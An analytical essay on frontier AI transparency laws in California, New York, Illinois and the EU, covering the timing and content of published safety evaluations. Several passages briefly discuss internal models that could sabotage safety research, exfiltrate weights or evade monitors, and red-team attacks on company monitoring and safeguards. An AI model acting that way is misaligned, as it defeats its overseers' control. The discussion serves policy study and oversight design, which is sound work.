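A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and it must keep the original text for five years. New York and Illinois have nearly identical clauses.

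The safety and security grounds are sensible, but "trade secrets" can be interpreted more broadly, because a company might regard its test methods as valuable. The redaction clause doesn't require any official to approve redactions before publication, so the developer initially decides what to redact.

Redactions may nevertheless be less of a problem than summaries. Readers can see where a company has blacked out a paragraph and read the reason, but nothing on the page shows that a finding has been left out of a summary, and the company doesn't have to explain the omission. Since the transparency report only has to contain summaries, a company can often keep a detail private without redacting it.

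The public sees even less about models that a company uses internally. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. In New York, the regulator has to agree to any alternative schedule. California's filings are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Because these regular filings are only summaries, they give the state no more of the underlying test data than the public gets.

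### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from SB 53, but amendments brought the two laws close together. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that its broad obligations were not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law left out the third-party audits in earlier drafts. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found that the two laws now have largely identical scope.

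The California and New York laws still differ in two ways that could matter. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A regulator could use New York's wording to reject a framework that consists of general principles. New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. New York may therefore be able to demand fuller test results without passing another law, although a developer might challenge how far that power extends.

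New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people but contains nothing about how the model performed, so it resembles the registration that Guha and colleagues describe. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

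Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out its requirement for annual independent audits, which neither of the other states has. The law requires the same summaries in the transparency report as California does, but they must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make it easier to compare many companies' reports, but a program can't verify a score that the summary omits.

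In Illinois, the disclosure statement is due from January 1, 2027, and the framework and audits from January 1, 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no start date. It arguably applies from 2027, when the law takes effect, but the reports are supposed to summarise assessments made under a framework that isn't required until 2028. This uncertainty probably makes little practical difference, because a large developer that releases a model in California already has to publish the same summaries there.

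AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and also describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, but some legislators already want to go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor to New York's law would require audits by state-licensed auditors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

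### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much stronger than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and updated the law's scope. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security.

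Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53 to carry out the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues. The legislature narrowed the bill further.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Earlier drafts of SB 53 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Main financial threshold | $100 million in training costs | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
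| Safety plan | Protocol with tests and a means of shutdown | Detailed protocol with testing procedures | Framework on ten topics |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Who could update the law's scope | The new board | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the mid-2025 draft as requiring detailed protocols covering testing procedures, risk assessments and plans to reduce risk. The Assembly committee records that later amendments simplified the disclosures "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also made assessments of internal use confidential, although an earlier version would have required developers to publish them. The final bill narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm,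 added the exception for good-faith statements, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Anthropic and a coalition of labour and civil society groups supported SB 53. Two industry groups opposed it outright, and three more opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The result is consistent with the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) finding that state bills had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

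SB 53 requires developers to state how they manage catastrophic risk and to summarise their conclusions, but it no longer requires them to let an independent auditor examine those statements. Illinois has since used the same template and restored the audits, which suggests that a weak first law doesn't necessarily stop other states from passing a stronger one. SB 53 still singles out models by the computing power used to train them, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 had less influence than one might expect.

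### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test and applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to nearly all general-purpose models. It requires a developer to prepare technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to give this to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. The developer must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, and adopt a copyright policy. The only document it must publish is a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

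Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the work. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. An annex to the Act requires their technical documentation to include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and the results. They must therefore disclose the results themselves, not just the summary that SB 53 requires, but to a regulator rather than the public.

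These articles are general, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and following it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

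Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety and security framework, much like California's, and gives it to the AI Office. It also submits a report for each model, in which it must explain why it considers the remaining systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margins it relied on and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The developer must describe the evaluations and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. It must include any reports from independent outside evaluators, as long as confidentiality and security allow.

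The sample requirement is small but useful. If the imagined company reports that its model answered 61% of laboratory questions correctly, an official can read some of the answers and judge whether the company marked them fairly. Five answers are too few to settle that question, but they could reveal a broken test or a model that refused questions it could have answered. A California summary may not include any answers.

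Developers must give the AI Office their framework and model reports without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The Code calls on developers to publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

Under the AI Act, these duties apply to new models from August 2, 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act focused on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

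### One model on its release day

Suppose the company with the virology model releases it in California, Illinois and the EU in March 2028, when all the duties above should apply. It used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, earned $2 billion in the previous year and signed the EU's Code. It publishes only the minimum that each regime requires. On release day, an outsider could read the following documents:

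- **California:** the company's framework, with a note about any redactions, and a transparency report. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It also summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took under its framework.
- **Illinois:** the same framework and report, with the summaries in a machine-readable format, and a state list showing that the company has filed its disclosure statement. The first audit report might not exist yet.
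- **European Union:** a summary of the content used to train the model, and possibly shortened versions of the company's framework and model report.

Anyone in the world can read the documents that California's law requires a company to publish on its website. The public can't read the full model report, which goes to the AI Office in Brussels, or the company's summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model, which go to California officials.

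The score of 61% might not appear in any document the outsider can read. The two successful attacks might appear only as a remark that the safeguards "performed well, with isolated exceptions". The AI Office would learn much more, because the model report has to describe the evaluations and explain why the company accepted the remaining risk. If the company had released the same model in December 2026, Illinois would not yet have required any of these documents, but the California and EU requirements would have been the same.

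## When the evidence must be produced

California's SB 53 does not guarantee outsiders time to read the evidence before release, while the developer can still change the model. It requires the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish the report and launch the model at the same time. The company may also have used the model internally for months by then.

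### What counts as release

SB 53's duty to publish applies when a developer deploys a model, which means letting outsiders use, copy or modify it or build it into other software. The law's text, in AGORA's archive, exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A public launch clearly counts as deployment.

It is less clear whether a limited preview counts as a release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic did not plan to sell the model generally, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Such a preview probably counts, because partners who use the model to look for flaws in their own software are third parties. But a company could try to claim the exception by describing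 a preview as mainly a test.

Under SB 53, a company that builds a new tool on an existing model owes a new report only if the modification is substantial, and the law largely leaves the company to judge that. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the Code lists access to additional tools and extra computing power when answering as changes that can require an updated model report. A chatbot that gains the ability to run code and order laboratory supplies might therefore need new evidence under the Code but not under SB 53.

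Delaney and colleagues suggest a test that regulators could apply to models used inside a company. A system needs attention if it is riskier than anything the developer has released because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a new method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. Adding one tool, fixing a bug or rewording the model's standing instructions would not be enough to meet the test.

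A company can also profit from a model without giving anyone access to it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People who read the proof did not get to use the model, so publishing the proof was not a deployment. A company could arguably sell drug designs or software from a private model without ever having to publish a transparency report.

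Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download is also a deployment, but the timing of the evidence matters more. If outsiders find a serious flaw in a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model. It cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and they can remove the safeguards with further training. Evidence published on the day of release can still help others prepare, but it comes too late to change the model.

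### Why release may be the wrong moment

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before its launch. This period has probably shortened since then, though outsiders often don't know how long it is. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7.

Internal use can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. A model with that access could sabotage safety research or help an employee steal its parameters. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share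 AI models.

A launch date also puts pressure on the people who test the model. If an evaluation is the only thing left to finish before a launch, staff will probably finish it on time whether or not they do it well. According to a change log from Anthropic (2026), the company's policy used to require evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it completed one round three days late. Testers used the extra days to improve their elicitation, and Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Periodic deadlines like this one also create pressure, so abandoning release as the trigger would not remove it. But a company can lose customers by postponing a launch, whereas Anthropic lost little by missing its own deadline by three days.

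The most serious objection is that a developer that never releases a model never has to publish a transparency report on it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that companies might release fewer models to stay ahead of competitors. By November 2026, safety had become another reason to withhold them. More than two dozen sources told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be safely released. Some people there wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

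OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. If either company kept its best models private, California's public reports would describe its weaker models and omit the ones its staff feared most. A duty that applies only at release also gives a company a small extra reason not to release a model.

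### Why lawmakers use it anyway

Users, journalists and competitors notice when a model is released, and anyone can compare the release date with the date of its transparency report. Kwon and Casper explain that internal use has no such public signs, so regulators cannot independently find out which models a company is using or what those models can do.

It can also be hard to say when internal use begins. A few researchers try a model, then a team relies on it for some of its work, and eventually it helps run the company's experiments. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

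Enforcement can depend heavily on release, as it would under a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Officials could request a developer's code, training data and model weights, and the bill would bar a developer that did not comply from releasing its model. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and a ban on release would not deter a company that planned to use its model only internally. Such a model could operate for years before an employee exposed it.

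Tying the evidence to release also fits existing practice, since developers already publish system cards with new models and test a version close to the one people will use. Evidence from an early internal version may describe a model that no longer exists. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's testing before they allow it to be deployed.

These are good reasons to require evidence at release, but they don't justify requiring none earlier. Drug companies submit trial plans and results to the FDA before and during testing, long before they can sell the drug, and American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. In both industries, regulators learn about a hazard before a product reaches the market.

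### Reporting on models that stay inside

SB 53 requires developers to give the state confidential summaries about internal use. A developer's framework must also address the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's own oversight (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

European law is harder to interpret. The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the market, and the Code ties its detailed model reports to the same event. Kwon and Casper argue that a company may count as having placed a model on the market once it builds the model into a system for its own use, such as an internal coding agent. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also sets out the opposing arguments, which rest on exemptions for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and for testing or development before a product reaches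 the market. Until the AI Office or a court settles the question, officials may receive a company's general framework but no detailed report on its best internal model.

A useful report would explain what the model does and who can stop it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends disclosing which tasks the model performs, whether it works for minutes or for days without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It also recommends disclosing whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

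Delaney and colleagues would organise the evidence as a safety case about means, motive and opportunity, with separate arguments for a misbehaving model and a malicious employee. For example, a company might argue that its model cannot secretly alter training code, shows no inclination to, and could not do so without a monitor detecting it. They expect arguments based on a model's inability to weaken as models improve. Regulators would receive details of the defences against employees in a confidential annex, because publishing those details could help an employee evade the defences.

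The earliest deadline is before anyone at the company uses the model. This would protect against internal risks from the start, but the company would lose a lot of productivity while it waited. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Anthropic's review before internal use lasted 24 hours, so requiring a report by law at that point would probably lead to either a thin report or a long wait. Early publication could also reveal a new model to competitors and lead them to speed up their own work. A company could reduce that problem by reporting confidentially first and publishing after a short delay.

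Periodic reports cover the whole company and don't depend on any launch. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks by automating research or pursuing harmful aims of its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these reports go further than system cards by assessing overall risk and explaining why the company decided to continue.

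The weakness of periodic reports is the gap between them. Leading developers released several models within a few months in late 2026, so a report every six months might describe a model only after a newer one had replaced it. Until the next report, outsiders must assume that the last one still roughly applies. That assumption is reasonable if each model is slightly better than the last and the safeguards have some margin, but much less so if, as Mills reports, the companies' unreleased models are far more powerful than their public ones.

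Updates triggered by new evidence can fill the gap. Delaney and colleagues would give a company 14 days to report when a new model, a change or a serious incident undermines its safety case. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. But the company makes that determination itself, so slow testing would delay the start of the 30 days. A company could also treat each of fifty small changes as unimportant and never report their combined effect. Delaney and colleagues would therefore keep quarterly reports as a backstop.

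### One model's calendar

Suppose the company with the virology model finishes training it on November 1, 2027 and launches it on March 15, 2028. The table shows when each of four rules would require evidence. The release rule follows SB 53's requirements for public reports, and the last column uses the 14-day deadline from Delaney and colleagues.

| Date | Event | At release | Before internal use | Every quarter | Within 14 days of a significant change |
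|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2027 | Training ends | No | No | No | No |
| November 3 | Staff start using the model | No | Due | No | Due by November 17 |
| January 1, 2028 | A new quarter starts | No | No | Due | No |
| January 10 | More training makes the model much better at AI research | No | Due before staff use the new version | No | Due by January 24 |
| February 14 | Ten drug companies get a preview | Due | No | No | No |
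| March 1 | The red team gets past the safeguards twice | No | No | No | Due by March 15 |
| March 15 | Public launch | Unclear | No | No | No |
| April 1 | A new quarter starts | No | No | Due | No |
| April 20 | New tools raise the model's score from 61% to 74% | Company decides | Due if staff use the tools first | Not until July 1 | Due by May 4 |

Under the release rule, the public gets no report for the first 103 days of internal use. If the company successfully describes the preview as an evaluation, the wait is 133 days. If it never releases the model, it never has to report. The longest wait under the quarterly rule is shorter, but the state or the public still learns nothing for the first 59 days.

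The red team's success also shows a gap in the release rule. The company had published its report two weeks earlier, for the preview, so the report could not include the attacks. On March 15 the company could argue that it had already deployed this model and owed no second report, even though access was expanding from ten drug companies to the general public. A legislature could close this gap by requiring an updated report whenever a developer substantially widens access.

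A sensible law would combine a report at release with quarterly reports and the 14-day rule. The release report gives officials a date they can check, and the other two cover what happens before and after release. Requiring a full public report before any internal use seems too burdensome for every new version, but with a short confidential notice the regulator would at least know that the model exists.

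This combination would still fail if the company put the model's parameters online on March 15. The report on the two attacks could arrive that same day, too late for the company to fix the copies people had already downloaded. Strangers might then add the April tools, and none of the four rules would require the company to report the result. Developers of downloadable models should therefore publish the evidence at least several weeks before release, including tests of what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

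## What a published evaluation must contain to be useful

Publishing evidence on time achieves little if readers cannot interpret it. If the company with the virology model published only the scores of 61% for the model and 24% for human experts, a virologist would not know what the questions were, whether the experts took the same test, or how many other tests the company ran but did not report.

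McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Much of the standard would also suit tests of a model's ability to hack or do AI research. It scores only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws.

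### The threat, the questions and the scoring

A test score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which threat the test represents. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the ability the attacker would need from the model. In their example, a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree wants to make a dangerous pathogen but is held back mainly by poor laboratory technique. Questions about fixing failed experiments are relevant to that threat, but questions about the history of biological weapons are not. *Best Practice* (2026) likewise recommends that outside evaluators define what a test measures before running it and state what it leaves out. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, including the EU's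 AI officials.

Readers also need a sample question. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three developers' reports against STREAM. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps needed to make them. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. One sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would have made this much clearer.

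The format of the answers can change the result. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The improvement may not have shown on the easier version because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

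If a test uses written answers, the developer should also report who marked them. If people did, the report should give their qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If another AI model did, the developer should name it and report how well its marks matched those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously.

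### The model version and the effort behind the score

Developers save many versions of a model during training, so a report should identify the version they tested and explain how it differs from the one they released. It should also state which safeguards were active. A model may score low with safeguards on only because it refused to answer, and anyone who gets past the safeguards could still use the ability. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both with and without safeguards. The imagined company should report the 61% from a version that doesn't refuse, and the red team's two successes from the version it plans to sell.

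Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, for example by improving its instructions, giving it tools or letting it work for longer. Too little effort makes a model look weaker than it is, and tuning the instructions to suit one test can make it look stronger than it is. The International Network advises evaluators to record each change they make to their method during an evaluation, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

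The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model completes a difficult planning task in 10% of independent attempts. Someone who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one success. A developer could truthfully publish either figure. The 65% is more relevant if an attacker can recognise a good plan, and the 10% is more relevant if testing a plan takes months in a laboratory. A useful report gives both, along with the computing power and time allowed for each attempt.

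### Uncertainty and human baselines

If a company had written a different set of 300 questions of the same kind, its model would probably have scored slightly differently. A confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

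The virology model's score of 61% on 300 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 66%. If the test had only 33 questions and the model answered 20 correctly, the interval would be about 44% to 75%. Neither interval accounts for a faulty answer key or weak elicitation. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions and confuse different kinds of performance.

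A human baseline helps the reader judge whether a score is high. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others. Their comparison was also imperfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of the VCT than Gemini had. A report should therefore describe the experts, how the developer recruited and motivated them, and any differences between their test and the model's.

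### What a test with no failures can show

Developers may also rely on tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a company sends its model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The model could still have a small failure rate that 300 requests happened not to reveal.

If the model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

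(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | about one in a million |

If people send a model 100,000 dangerous requests a year, a 1% bound on its rate of harmful answers allows up to 1,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a harmful answer. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each answer would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years. An automated checker would be faster, but its own error rate would have to be extremely low.

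A small number of successes can be misleading. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine flights without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 requests are ten rewordings each of 30 basic requests, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the company has in effect run 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they search for requests that work and then reuse them. A failure rate on ordinary dangerous requests is weak evidence of how the model would withstand such a search. Readers of red-teaming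 results need to know how skilled the attackers were, how long they tried and what access they had.

The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% with no failures in 300 trials to about 1.6% with one. A company that dismisses the one failure as a glitch can report the lower figure, so it should publish its rules for excluding trials.

### The threshold and who ran the test

A developer that decides what counts as dangerous only after seeing the scores can choose a threshold its model passes. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those ranges before the test. In their example, undergraduates score 60% on a fairly easy test, so a model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has that skill, so the model would need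 more testing.

*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, calls for setting pass marks in advance. Its developers admit that they set none for their own test. They add that their system would have failed on two measures if the pass mark had been 0.80 on every measure, and they did not record a release.

Developers can also set a lower, early-warning threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' disclosures, describes a model that had crossed its developer's early-warning threshold for helping hackers but had not reached the first danger level. Readers learn more when developers publish both thresholds than when they report only that the danger level was "not reached."

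The reader also needs to know who ran the test and what they stood to gain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting an evaluation's background and the reasons for its design. Independence alone doesn't make a result reliable, because an outside evaluator with two days and a limited budget may find less than the developer's own staff.

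### How published reports score

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and all three authors then resolved any disagreements. The companies could object before the scores became final.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest totals for any single test were 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. No report met the criteria for giving a sample question, describing elicitation fully or stating what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusion. All three appeared before STREAM, so the companies did not yet have that standard to follow. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports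 because they were detailed, and those from other companies were probably worse.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, also found gaps in ordinary benchmark reporting. It collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, papers and company documents. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

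For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reports that 78% of 134,652 results had a missing setting, which is lower than the study's figure. The two counts may define a missing setting differently, so the lower figure is weak evidence that reporting has improved.

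Readers also struggle to find the information that developers do publish. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation for five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face. Some developers have become less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score in an annual transparency index fell from 60 to 31, and that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 183 later sources, and found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined.

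Governments have begun to write reporting standards too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a draft until March 31, 2026, but following the draft is voluntary. SB 53 lets a developer leave out most of the items in STREAM, but the EU's Code of Practice requires that the evaluations developers report to the AI Office be valid and reproducible.

### What readers can check in a 2026 system card

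Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The two products use the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it.

The card describes the threat clearly. Anthropic wants to know whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon, a level of ability it calls CB-1. The card gives the results of several automated tests alongside the scores Anthropic would consider notable.

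| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| VCT | At least the expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, with at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |

A reader can check that the first three results cross their thresholds and the fourth doesn't. These results fit Anthropic's conclusion that the model may have CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic also refers readers to its earlier cards for descriptions of the tests, where they can look for changes in the method or thresholds.

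One such change, to the VCT, reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the updated one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems reasonable because every score is far above the expert average. The reversal also shows that a gap of three or four points between models on this test is poor evidence that one is more dangerous. Readers can see this because Anthropic published both sets of scores.

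It is harder to check which model produced the results. One passage in the card says Anthropic ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A later passage says several scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, because the final model tended to refuse. The later passage is more specific and probably correct. Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot its human testers used as representative, but a reader would need access to both snapshots to verify that. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and none in another.

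Anthropic's chart shows each expert's rating separately, which is more informative than an average. On a scale from 0 to 4 for the model's help, two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. Publishing only their average of 2, a score none of them gave, would have hidden this disagreement. Readers still cannot tell who was right without seeing the conversations.

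Most readers cannot repeat these tests because they don't have direct access to Mythos 5.1, let alone the helpful-only snapshot. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found the same difficulty with the previous card, where several of the strongest results depended on private testing methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google.

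A system card can also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes in its card for GPT-6 Astra, including a September 22 note that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added results for the new versions. Readers can use such a list to check whether a score they cite is still current.

### Tests that readers never see

The 3/*n* rule assumes that a company reports every trial it runs. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the company trains 20 versions with that same failure rate and tests each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A company that published only the clean result would present an upper bound of 1% as strong evidence, even though it had tested versions until one passed.

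Medicine shows how much selective reporting can distort the evidence. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive, and only three were published as negative.

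Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) seemed positive. In the FDA's complete set, 51% were positive. The published articles also exaggerated the drugs' average effect by about a third. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. They could measure the distortion only because the FDA had a full list of the trials and the outcomes each had planned to measure.

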